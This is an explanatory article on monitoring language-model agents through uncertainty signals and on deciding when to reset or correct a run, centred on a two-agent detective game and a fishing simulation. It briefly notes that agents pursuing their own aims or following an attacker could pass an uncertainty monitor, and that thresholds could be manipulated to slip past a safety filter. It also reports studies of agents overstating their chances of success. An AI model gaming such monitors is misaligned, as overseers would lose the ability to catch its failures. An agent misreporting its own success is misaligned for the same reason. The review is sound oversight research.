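# Monitoring language model agents by their uncertainty and deciding when to intervene

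## What the monitor watches and what it decides

Uncertainty monitoring is a way of supervising AI systems that work through a task in many steps. An overseer reads a measure of how unsure the system is about its next move and interrupts the work when failure looks likely. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) built a detective game in which two language models have to pick a culprit out of a line-up. One model, the Accuser, has the culprit's description but knows nothing about the suspects, while the other, Intel, has every suspect's description but does not know which of them is the culprit. They exchange messages about features such as hats and watches, and the Accuser can end the game at any turn by naming someone. It might be about to do so while four suspects still fit what it has heard, even though another question might have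 identified the culprit. The overseer looks for such moments and restarts the conversation.

In this field, an *agent* is a language model that acts in steps: it reasons, takes an action such as calling a tool or sending a message, and reads the result. Several agents that exchange messages or share resources while working on one task form a *multi-agent system*. A *run*, which papers usually call a "trajectory", is the sequence of steps from the start of a task to its end. The *monitor* oversees the run and can be a small statistical classifier, another language model or an alert system that a person watches. An *intervention* is any change to a run triggered by the monitor, such as a reset, a hint, an action written by a stronger model or a question to a person.

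Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, formalize the single-agent case. At each turn the model samples an action from a probability distribution that depends on everything in its memory and on its last observation. The environment returns a new observation, and a fixed rule updates the state. Because the action is random, the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. When there are several agents, each one's messages become part of what the others act on. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on responsible multi-agent systems, warn that agents can accept a fact another agent made up as valid input, and that the fact can gain credibility as they repeat it. Most measurements in this field still come from a single agent with an external monitor, and Oh and colleagues list the multi-agent case as an open problem.

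### Five links

The monitor computes a *signal* from the agent's latest output and turns it into a *forecast* of whether the run will fail. If the forecast crosses a *threshold*, an *intervention* changes the run. The *outcome* may be better or worse than it would have been without the intervention.

Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. The signal may stay flat while the agent makes mistakes. An accurate signal may still be a poor predictor of the outcome, because the agent later changes course. A good forecast is useless if it never crosses the threshold for intervening. And a well-founded alarm can trigger a correction that does harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model that predicted the failures of single agents very well, but the corrections it triggered lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points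 and left another's roughly unchanged.

Researchers have tended to work on one part of the problem at a time. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes two main lines of work. One trains models to predict failure from records of past runs. The other takes a monitor's output as given and builds a decision rule around it, with a statistical guarantee on false alarms. Such a guarantee limits how often the monitor interrupts a good run, but interrupting a bad run may still not help.

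### Entropy as a signal

The commonest starting point for a signal is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the Accuser has four suspects left and the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first term contributes about 0.03 and each of the other three about 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is about 1.28 nats. Entropy is zero when one option has probability 1, and its maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so the Accuser in the second case is close to choosing at random.

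Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which turn 1.28 nats into 1.85 bits, so a threshold from one paper may need converting before it is applied to another's measurements. Papers can also measure the entropy of different distributions. Barbi and colleagues use the model's probabilities at the words where it names a suspect. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) instead counts how often each type of action occurs in a log, which requires no access to the model. High entropy in these counts can come from useful exploration or indecision, and low entropy can come from focus or rigidity.

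Entropy is calculated from the model's own probabilities, which are not probabilities of being correct. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* makes this point about multi-agent systems and adds that uncertainty measured at one step doesn't account for what that step inherited from earlier decisions.

That 2026 paper describes tracking the inheritance with a network that has a node for each agent's decision and a link wherever one decision depends on another.

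The signal can also miss a fault altogether. When *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) fed an agent faulty tool results, action entropy rose at most briefly. But under one type of fault, the agent's most probable action changed in 15 of the 22 cases where entropy had room to rise. The agent had switched from one high-probability action to another, and entropy does not depend on which action is most probable.

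### What a high reading can mean

The reading may be high because Intel has not yet told the Accuser who wears a hat. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and is called *epistemic*. One more question removes it. The reading may also be high because the game's instructions fit two suspects equally well. This uncertainty comes from the task itself and is called *aleatoric*. The agent cannot remove it by searching. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor should distinguish the two because they call for different responses. Missing knowledge calls for looking something up or deferring to someone better informed, while an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question.

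In theory, total uncertainty can be split into a part due to ambiguity and a part due to missing knowledge. For a collection of models that all fit the training data, the entropy of their averaged prediction equals the average of their separate entropies (the ambiguity part) plus a term for how much they disagree (the knowledge part). Suppose two such models choose between two actions. If each is certain but they choose opposite actions, the averaged prediction is 50–50 and its entropy is 0.69 nats, all from disagreement. If each model is itself split 50–50, the entropy is again 0.69 nats, but all from ambiguity. A monitor that measures only the total cannot distinguish these cases.

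In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. Lin and colleagues note that an operator normally runs one model, which leaves no disagreement between models to measure, so the formula counts all of the model's ignorance as ambiguity. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, find that the definitions conflict. If two models are certain of opposite answers, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined by disagreement, and almost zero when defined by how many candidate models remain. They also point out that an agent can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty by asking follow-up questions. Some evidence suggests that the distinction is still usable. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model labelled the source of the uncertainty on each question. Clarifying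 the question greatly reduced uncertainty labelled as ambiguity and hardly changed uncertainty labelled as missing knowledge.

Entropy can also be high because several actions are equally good. If the Accuser could equally well begin by asking about the hat, the shirt, the watch or the mood, a good model gives each question a probability of 0.25. The entropy is then 1.39 nats, higher than for the Accuser who was nearly guessing, even though nothing is wrong. Oh and colleagues regard this problem as unsolved for agents, since most intermediate steps allow several valid actions.

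Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect on plain question answering, without agents. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one with a crucial detail removed. They scored each uncertainty measure by how well it picks out the answers to discard, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Average token entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.41 on those with several valid answers. *Stated confidence*, the probability a model gives, when asked, that its answer is right, fell from 0.61 to 0.26. Removing a detail caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked what the question meant; they settled on one reading and answered it with low measured uncertainty. An ambiguous task may therefore never prompt the clarifying question it needs, because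 measured uncertainty stays low.

### Calibration and ranking

A forecast can be good in two separate ways. It is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 70% of runs with a 70% forecast of success do succeed. It ranks well if failed runs get riskier scores than successful ones. The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

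An agent's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still separate failed runs from successful ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that two runs succeed with stated confidence of 0.99 and 0.97, and two fail with 0.95 and 0.93. The agent is badly overconfident, because its average confidence is 0.96 and its success rate is 50%. Yet each failed run has lower confidence than both successful runs, so AUROC is 1.0. A monitor that flags runs below 0.96 would catch both failures and neither success, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. Lin and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a forecast that always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which run to interrupt.

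Real monitors can also rank runs well while giving inaccurate probabilities. On runs by one of the agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested, the critic had an AUROC of 0.98, but its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points on average. A standard correction reduced that error to about 14 points. This kind of correction rescales the probabilities without changing their order, but a fixed threshold then flags different runs.

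Uncertainty signals read directly from agents are often weak at ranking failures above successes. When Oh and colleagues tested two models as single agents on simulated customer-service tasks, token entropy had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. Performance also depends on when the signal is read. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed single agents through long web-research tasks. Stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no signal exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point.

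If some tasks are much harder than others, a monitor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about how a particular run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how well monitors rank runs when the comparison is limited to successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. This is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to restart a run.

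### False alarms and missed failures

A *false alarm* is a trigger on a run that would have succeeded if left alone. A *missed failure* is a run that fails without a trigger. Say a monitor watches 100 runs, 20 of which are heading for failure, and fires on 15 of those and on 8 of the 80 good ones. It misses 5 failures and disturbs only 10% of the good runs, but 8 of its 23 alarms, about a third, are false. If only 5 of the 100 runs were heading for failure and the monitor fired on the same share of each group, about seven in ten alarms would be false. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

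False alarms, meaning alarms on runs that would have succeeded if left alone, are hard to count because once the monitor has intervened, nobody sees how the run would have ended. Barbi and colleagues read 50 alarms from their two-agent game and found a concrete problem in 76% of them. The other 24% may be false alarms, and so may some of the 76%, since an agent can make a mistake and recover from it.

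Re-running is a better test. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, let single agents finish their tasks undisturbed, then replayed the same runs with a correction inserted at each step in turn. On runs that had already succeeded, a correction at a random step lowered the average score with every method they tried. So a false alarm can lower the score as well as waste computation, and a high risk of failure is not enough reason to intervene. The monitor needs to estimate the *intervention advantage*, which is the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of letting the run continue. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

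### Confused agents and agents with other aims

The monitor that Barbi and colleagues built caught agents that had passed on false information, repeatedly asked about the same suspect, lost track of their role or failed to recall what their partner had said. They call these agents "rogue", which is an unfortunate word because the agents were confused and none was working against its partner.

Uncertainty monitoring was designed to detect this kind of confusion. An agent that pursued its own goal or followed an attacker's instructions could be quite certain of its next action, so there is no reason to expect its entropy to rise. Hu and colleagues therefore treat hallucination separately from collusion between agents and from deliberate attacks. Oh and colleagues add that an adversary could manipulate the uncertainty thresholds to get past a safety filter.

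The signal also misses some honest mistakes, because agents can be confident and wrong. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a failure it calls the "silent lead", in which the agent in charge never contacts a colleague that holds material the task needs, even though the directory lists that colleague. Every step the agent takes may look confident, and the monitor can't measure the step that would have saved the task because the agent never takes it.

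## A complete monitor, step by step

Barbi and colleagues tested every step from signal to outcome with several agents working together, which is still unusual. They first released the work in February 2025, using models from 2024: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama-3.1-70B from Meta, and Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-1.5-110B from Alibaba. Current models are far stronger, so the success rates don't show what agents can do now. The differences between monitored and unmonitored games are more useful.

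### The detective game

The game is called WhoDunitEnv and has two versions. In the asymmetric version, the Accuser and Intel face ten suspects. Each suspect has about a dozen attributes, nearly all with only two possible values, so many suspects look alike. On its turn the Accuser can ask whether a particular suspect has a particular property, ask for general information, or accuse someone. Intel can answer yes or no, or it can instead send a broad message that names one property, such as a black hat, and lists every suspect who has it. The game ends with an accusation or after 31 turns, and running out of turns counts as a loss.

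In the symmetric version, all the agents have the same role. Every agent sees full descriptions of 20 suspects, and each holds a few facts about the culprit that the others lack. An agent can share a fact, skip its turn or accuse a suspect. The limit is 20 turns. An agent that accuses before the others have shared their facts can lose the game for the whole group.

The agents often struggled when the prompts mentioned suspects and culprits, perhaps because of their safety training. So the researchers told the agents they were looking for an award winner instead, which left the logic of the game unchanged.

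One logged game shows how a team goes wrong. The culprit had blue eyes, a brown hat and a sad mood. Intel's broad messages had already established that only suspects 3 and 8 had blue eyes and that suspect 8 wore a black hat, which left suspect 3. Intel had also listed everyone in a happy mood, without including suspect 3. But when the Accuser asked directly, Intel replied that suspect 3 was not sad. The Accuser believed this. On turn 25 of 31, it abandoned suspect 3, the correct answer, and asked for general information to find another suspect who fitted the description, although none existed.

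### The fishing task

The second environment, GovSim, is an existing simulation in which agents share a stock of fish. In each round they decide how much to catch, then discuss their plans. Whatever is left doubles before the next round, up to the original amount. If the stock starts at 100, it recovers fully when the agents take 50, but when they take 60, the remaining 40 grow to only 80. The fishery survives if the stock stays above 5 for 12 rounds. Efficiency is the total catch relative to the most the agents could have taken sustainably, which for a stock of 100 is 50 a round, or 600 over the 12 rounds.

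The two environments differ in what a monitor can undo. Until someone makes an accusation, the detectives have only exchanged information, so the monitor can restart the whole game. In GovSim, caught fish can't be put back, so the monitor can only erase the latest discussion from the agents' memory and let them hold it again. Barbi and colleagues call the first kind of state *reversible* and the second *irreversible*.

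### From token probabilities to three statistics

Each agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. The monitor looks at every place in the reasoning and the action where the agent writes a suspect's number or, in GovSim, an amount of fish. At each place, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The monitor uses only the ten most probable tokens, because the full distribution may not be available for commercial models. Ten tokens cannot cover all the suspects in the 20-suspect version.

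From these probabilities the monitor computes three statistics. The first is entropy, H, which is the average of −ln p over the options. The quantity −ln p is often called the *surprise* of an option: small for a likely option and large for an unlikely one. *Varentropy* is the variance of the surprise:

V = Σ p (−ln p − H)²

The paper's appendix prints a minus sign in front of this sum, which must be a slip, since a variance cannot be negative. *Kurtosis* uses fourth powers in place of squares, and is large when a few options are far more surprising than the rest:

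K = Σ p (−ln p − H)⁴ / V²

The confident Accuser from before gives the four suspects probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The likely suspect has a surprise of 0.03 and each of the others 4.61, with an average, weighted by probability, of 0.17. The varentropy is 0.97 × 0.14² + 0.03 × 4.44², or about 0.61. The hesitant Accuser's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give surprises of 0.92, 1.20, 1.61 and 2.30. The varentropy is only about 0.18 because these surprises are much closer to their weighted average of 1.28.

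| Probabilities | Entropy | Varentropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 31 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | undefined |

So varentropy is more than three times as high for the agent that is nearly certain. It is zero both when the model is certain and when all the options are equally likely. It measures how uneven the surprise is, so the paper's description of it as a measure of uncertainty is misleading. That need not harm the monitor, because a classifier can learn from past games whether a high or a low value is the bad sign, but it makes the monitor harder to interpret. For Qwen-2.5-72B as Accuser, the best monitor used only varentropy and the turn number. The paper doesn't give the weights, so a reader can't tell whether this monitor restarted games when the Accuser was undecided between suspects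 or nearly sure of one.

For each statistic, the monitor keeps the highest value from the turn, so a single hesitation in a long piece of reasoning is enough to raise the reading, even if the agent resolves it a sentence later.

### Training the classifier and choosing the threshold

To train the monitor for the detective game, the researchers let the agents play 210 games and recorded the statistics at each turn. They labeled every turn with the game's final result, so the early turns of a lost game counted as failures even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

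The researchers then fitted a *polynomial ridge classifier*. It multiplies the inputs together up to a chosen degree, gives each product a weight and adds everything up. With varentropy v, turn number t and degree 2, the predicted chance of success is

w₀ + w₁v + w₂t + w₃v² + w₄vt + w₅t²

With the vt term, the same varentropy can count for more on turn 25 than on turn 3. "Ridge" refers to a penalty on large weights, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training games.

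The researchers used a validation set of 90 further games to choose the statistics, the degree (from 1 to 5) and the threshold. A candidate monitor was right about a lost game if it would have fired on at least one turn, and wrong otherwise. It was also wrong if it would have fired on any turn of a game that the agents won. The researchers kept the candidate with the best predicted gain. This rule of thumb doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms on new games.

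The monitor differed by model and role. The one for Qwen-2.5-72B as Intel used entropy in a linear formula and fired when predicted success fell below 0.36. The one for Llama as Accuser used varentropy and kurtosis in a degree-5 polynomial and fired below 0.55. With the turn number as a third input, its formula had 56 terms, which is too complex to explain in words what the monitor responds to.

The monitor predicts failure but doesn't estimate whether a reset would help. This matters less in this game than it would elsewhere, because a restart returns the agents to the beginning, where their chance of winning is roughly their usual success rate, whatever has happened so far. The intervention advantage is then the usual success rate minus the predicted one, and if there is no penalty for using more turns, the monitor should trigger a reset whenever the prediction drops below the usual rate.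 Llama won 54% of its games without help, and the thresholds chosen for its two roles were 0.55 and 0.50. The thresholds for the other two models were well below their success rates, so those monitors intervene less readily. The value of a hint or correction in the middle of a run isn't fixed in this way, so the shortcut applies only to full restarts.

### Results in the detective game

Barbi and colleagues compared their monitor with games without intervention and with a monitor that resets at random, with the same probability on every turn. They tuned that probability on the validation games. The table gives the share of asymmetric games that the agents won, averaged over four runs of the same 180 test games (three runs for GPT-4o).

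| Model | No intervention | Random resets | Monitor, one reset | Monitor, two resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

"One reset" means one reset per agent. The Accuser and Intel have separate monitors, so a game can start over twice. Results also vary between runs on identical games. Llama's four runs with one reset ranged from 55.6% to 73.3%.

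The GPT-4o figure for two resets is doubtful. The appendix also lists precision, which is the success rate among games that ended in an accusation. Precision can't be lower than the overall success rate, because it only leaves out games that failed, yet the appendix lists it as lower for these three runs. If someone swapped the two columns by mistake, the true average is 64.6%, and a second reset made GPT-4o worse.

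Games with more attempts take more turns. Averaged over the models, asymmetric games were 1.6 times as long with one reset and 1.9 times as long with two. Symmetric games were 1.4 and 1.6 times as long.

Gains in the symmetric version were smaller. One reset added 4.5 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 7.0 for Llama and 4.1 for GPT-4o, and a second reset added nothing. The researchers suggest that agents that can only share fixed facts make fewer communication mistakes. For Qwen, random resets raised the success rate from 61.5% to 64.2%, compared with 66.1% with the monitor, so more than half the gain came without monitoring.

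Llama made the largest gain in the detective game, 17.4 points, with two resets in a harder asymmetric version with 14 suspects. The researchers had trained the monitor on games with ten suspects, and it also worked with six, where two resets added 16.5 points. A monitor can therefore still work when the difficulty changes, at least within the same game.

### A second attempt or a well-timed one

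Anyone who fails four times in ten will do better with a second try, so it is fair to ask whether the monitor contributes anything. A short calculation helps. Suppose that a game succeeds with probability s, and that a restarted game has the same chance. The monitor restarts a share f of the games that were going to fail and a share g of those that were going to succeed. Restarting the bad games wins back (1 − s) × f × s, and restarting the good ones throws away s × g × (1 − s). The difference is

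gain = s(1 − s)(f − g)

A monitor that restarts good and bad games equally often has f = g and gains nothing, no matter how many games it restarts. Random resets did slightly better than that, probably because a monitor that fires with a fixed chance per turn is more likely to restart long games, and the longest games are those where the agents run out of time.

For Qwen-2.5-72B, s(1 − s) is 0.24, so a monitor that restarted every failing game once and no others would add 24 points. The real monitor added 10.3 points, which implies a difference between f and g of about 0.43. The difference is the same for Llama and about 0.27 for GPT-4o. These values are rough because some games are harder than others and some restarted twice. They are consistent with the paper's finding that 20% of games failed without any trigger. Between 38% and 46% of undisturbed games failed, so the monitors missed roughly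 half of the failures.

The turn counts also suggest that timing matters. Qwen's games averaged 31.7 turns with one monitored reset and 34.3 with random resets, so Qwen won more games in slightly fewer turns with the monitor. The candidate monitor that had done worst on the validation games reached 62.0%, no better than random, while the second-best candidate reached 69.3%. The method's gains come from second attempts, but in the asymmetric game nearly all the benefit depends on giving them to the right games.

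### Which failures the resets prevented

The appendix suggests that, for two of the three models, the monitor mostly kept games from ending without an accusation, although the paper presents it as a way to stop an agent before it makes a bad final move. Dividing the success rate by the precision gives the share of games that ended in an accusation, which lets us separate wrong accusations from games that ran out of time. Out of 100 games without intervention, Qwen-2.5-72B named the right suspect in about 60, named the wrong one in 17 and ran out of turns in 23. With one reset, the figures were 70, 16 and 14. Llama's games without an accusation fell from 28 to 15, while its wrong accusations rose slightly. Only GPT-4o, which nearly always accused someone, made clearly fewer wrong accusations, down from about 38 to 31.

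The monitor clearly beat random resets, but how much the entropy, varentropy and kurtosis added is an open question, because the turn number is always one of its inputs too. A team that has accused nobody by turn 25 is in trouble whatever its token probabilities are, and a rule such as "restart if there is no accusation by turn 20" might have achieved part of the same gain. The February 2025 version of the paper doesn't test a monitor that uses the turn number alone, or what happens if the agents simply get more turns. The worst candidate monitor also used the turn number and barely helped, which is some evidence that the turn number is not enough, but its threshold may have been badly chosen.

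### What set the monitor off

The 50 alarms that Barbi and colleagues reviewed all came from Llama's asymmetric games. The most common fault was false information, like Intel's answer about suspect 3, at 48%. Agents repeated questions in 16% of cases, lost their roles in 8% and failed to recall information in 4%. The other 24% had no identifiable fault. Alarms in games that the agents won tended to come early, and the researchers think many of these flagged mistakes from which the agents recovered.

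A narrower intervention, in which only the agent that triggered the alarm repeated its step and the rest of the conversation stayed as it was, showed no sign of a benefit. Qwen-2.5-72B won 56.6% of its games this way, compared with 59.8% when left alone, a difference small enough to be chance. The large share of false information helps to explain this result. In the game about suspect 3, Intel's false answer would still have been in the conversation however many times the Accuser repeated its turn. An alarm on one agent can result from another agent's error, so a reset has to remove the message that carried the error.

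### Results on fishing and code

In GovSim, the fishery of Qwen-1.5-110B survived in 7 of 20 games without the monitor (35%) and 11 of 20 with it (55%). This difference is the 20% gain reported in the paper's abstract. The 95% intervals run from about 15% to 55% without the monitor and from 33% to 77% with it, so the difference of four games could easily be luck. The fisheries lasted 1.2 rounds longer on average with the monitor, and efficiency hardly changed (49.4% without the monitor, 48.8% with it).

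GPT-4o kept its fishery alive in every game, with or without the monitor. Its efficiency rose from 69.1% to 76.0% with the monitor, though the intervals again overlapped. The February version gives no random-reset baseline for GovSim, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of repeating the discussion.

In the version they published in July 2025, Barbi and colleagues added code generation, where the largest gain was 2.5%. Code generation is much closer than a guessing game to what people use agents for. One task type is weak evidence, but the small gain suggests that the detective game may be unusually favourable to restarts.

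### Conditions for using the method

The monitor needs a supply of finished runs with known results. The detective game took 300 for each version, counting training and validation, and GovSim took 40. This is cheap in a simulation, where 180 detective games with GPT-4o cost about $30 and a fishing game about $8. It is much more expensive when each failed run breaks something. Barbi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest future work on training the monitor while the agents are in use, while trying to keep the number of failures low. The researchers also fitted a separate monitor for each model and role, so the need for data is greater than these totals. An operator who replaces the underlying model will probably have to collect the data again.

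The agents must also succeed some of the time. The researchers left Llama-3-70B and Qwen-1.5-72B out of the GovSim experiment because their fisheries almost never survived, which gave the classifier no successes to learn from. Even a perfect monitor would not have helped, because a restart only lets the agents retry a task they almost always fail. The factor s(1 − s) also shrinks when agents are very good. If a newer model won 95% of its detective games, a single restart could add at most about 5 percentage points, and a few false alarms would cancel part of that gain.

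## Measuring uncertainty at one step and over a whole run

The monitor in the detective game read token probabilities at the places where an agent named a suspect. Most tasks have no equivalent places, and some commercial models don't return token probabilities. Operators can use other signals, which differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require. A monitor also has to combine readings from many steps into one forecast for the run, and good readings at each step don't guarantee a good forecast. All the measurements in this section come from single agents.

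### Signals at a single step

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states, either in its latest action or in the whole task. Any model that produces text can give it, using one extra line of output per step. The usual error is overconfidence. Lin and colleagues report in their survey that models tend to give high, round numbers, and that training on human preferences can make overconfidence worse. Stated confidence can also shift towards what the person or system the model is talking to seems to want to hear.

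Token probabilities cost nothing extra if the model's supplier returns them. The monitor usually averages the surprise, −ln p, over the tokens of a step. But the average mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It's Paris", the first token raises the average even though both give the same answer. Oh and colleagues say the average also becomes less informative when the output is long and free-form.

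A monitor can also ask the model the same question several times and measure agreement. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* first groups the samples by meaning, using a second model to check whether two answers imply each other, and then computes entropy over the groups. Suppose that ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy over the exact strings is 1.28 nats, but grouping by meaning splits the samples 90–10 and lowers it to 0.33 nats. Each sample requires a full generation, and the measured uncertainty is still low when the model makes the same mistake every time.

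*P(True)* is a form of self-evaluation. The monitor shows the model the question and the model's own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on agents that answered questions using Wikipedia or web search. Its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and in eight of nine comparisons was slightly lower than that of the average token probability, which needs no extra model call.

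A small classifier, often called a *probe*, can learn to predict errors from the model's internal activations. It takes little enough compute to run at every step, and activations sometimes contain signs of an error that don't appear in the output. The operator needs access to the model's internals and labeled examples. Researchers train most probes on factual questions, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether such probes also recognize wrong actions in a long run with tools.

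| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | One line of output | Too high |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | Counts doubt about wording as doubt about content |
| Agreement among samples | Text | One generation per sample | A mistake in every sample looks certain |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | The model misjudges its own answer |
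| Probe | Internal activations, labeled examples | Almost none after training | May not carry over to new kinds of task |

An operator using a closed model can count only on getting text, which is enough to ask the model for its confidence or to compare repeated samples. Access to token probabilities varies. Zhao and colleagues could compute likelihood scores for GPT-4o but listed entropy as unavailable. In February 2026, Oh and colleagues wrote that most frontier models tested on hard agent tasks don't consistently return probabilities. A monitor that depends on token probabilities may stop working when the operator switches to a newer model.

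### Sampling actions instead of answers

Grouping samples by meaning works for answers because a language model can judge whether two sentences imply each other. Commands are harder to compare. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, in which case disagreement between samples overstates the uncertainty. The same command can also have different effects. For example, running a command that deletes the newest file twice removes two different files. Whether two links on a web page amount to the same action depends on what the agent is looking for.

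Comparing the text of two commands doesn't reliably show whether they do the same thing. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between two sampled decisions by approximate string matching. By that measure, deleting "notes1" and deleting "notes2" are nearly the same action, but two differently written commands that list the same files are far apart.

A monitor that samples whole runs can compare their outcomes instead of individual commands. However, the runs may differ because a website or tool responded differently, so their spread reflects differences in the environment as well as in the agent's behavior. Sampling whole runs also takes a lot of compute, and Oh and colleagues consider it infeasible for long tasks. If an action can't be undone, repeated runs are impossible unless the operator has a simulation. Code is the easiest case because the monitor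 can run a program against tests instead of relying entirely on estimates from the model.

### How agents overrate themselves

These difficulties make stated confidence attractive, and several recent studies have tested it on agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark in which a typical solution changes about 100 lines over four files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. In one condition it saw only the task description, before any work began, and in another it reviewed the finished patch.

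| Model | Actual success | Forecast after seeing the patch | AUROC before work | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's forecasts of success before work began averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and conditions, 62% of forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. A monitor that acted only on low forecasts would therefore miss most failures.

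The reviewers ranked tasks slightly less accurately after seeing the patch than before. The differences are within the margin of error for 100 tasks, but they go the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that saw only the description estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on a setting name that it couldn't look up. The agent that saw the patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

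Asking the reviewer to find bugs, rather than to say whether the patch is correct, lowered the forecasts. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. A bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field anyway and gave it 25%, and the fix did fail. For Claude, the prompt reduced the average gap between forecasts and actual success rates from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, it lowered forecasts by about the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), and the ranking didn't improve. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts reduced the gap from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt reduced it only to 0.30. A bug-hunting review also costs more than twice as much as an ordinary one ($0.52 against $0.23). An operator with some labeled runs can correct a uniform bias at almost no cost, so it is worth checking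 whether a new prompt improves the ranking before paying for it.

Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gaps may have changed, but capability alone doesn't seem to close them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident. Larger and newer models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

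They also offered the models a series of nine work contracts, each paying $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure, with even odds that the model could do the job. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many accepted too many contracts. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they saw their results, mostly because they raised their threshold for accepting a contract. Their confidence hardly became a better signal of which contracts they could complete.

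The two studies found different trends in confidence during a run. In the SWE-bench Pro study, the separate agents usually became less confident as they read more of a run, whether or not the run later succeeded. When Barkan and colleagues questioned working agents after each tool call, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

### Why step scores do not multiply

If each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.98 and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. This explains why agents that rarely make a mistake can still fail at most long tasks. It also suggests a simple way to forecast whether a run will succeed: multiply together the agent's confidence values for each step.

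Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why multiplying step confidences can misjudge a run's chance of success, even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a run has two steps, both must succeed for the run to succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose heads makes only step 1 succeed and tails makes only step 2 succeed. A confidence of 1/2 is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only them can distinguish the two.

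For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

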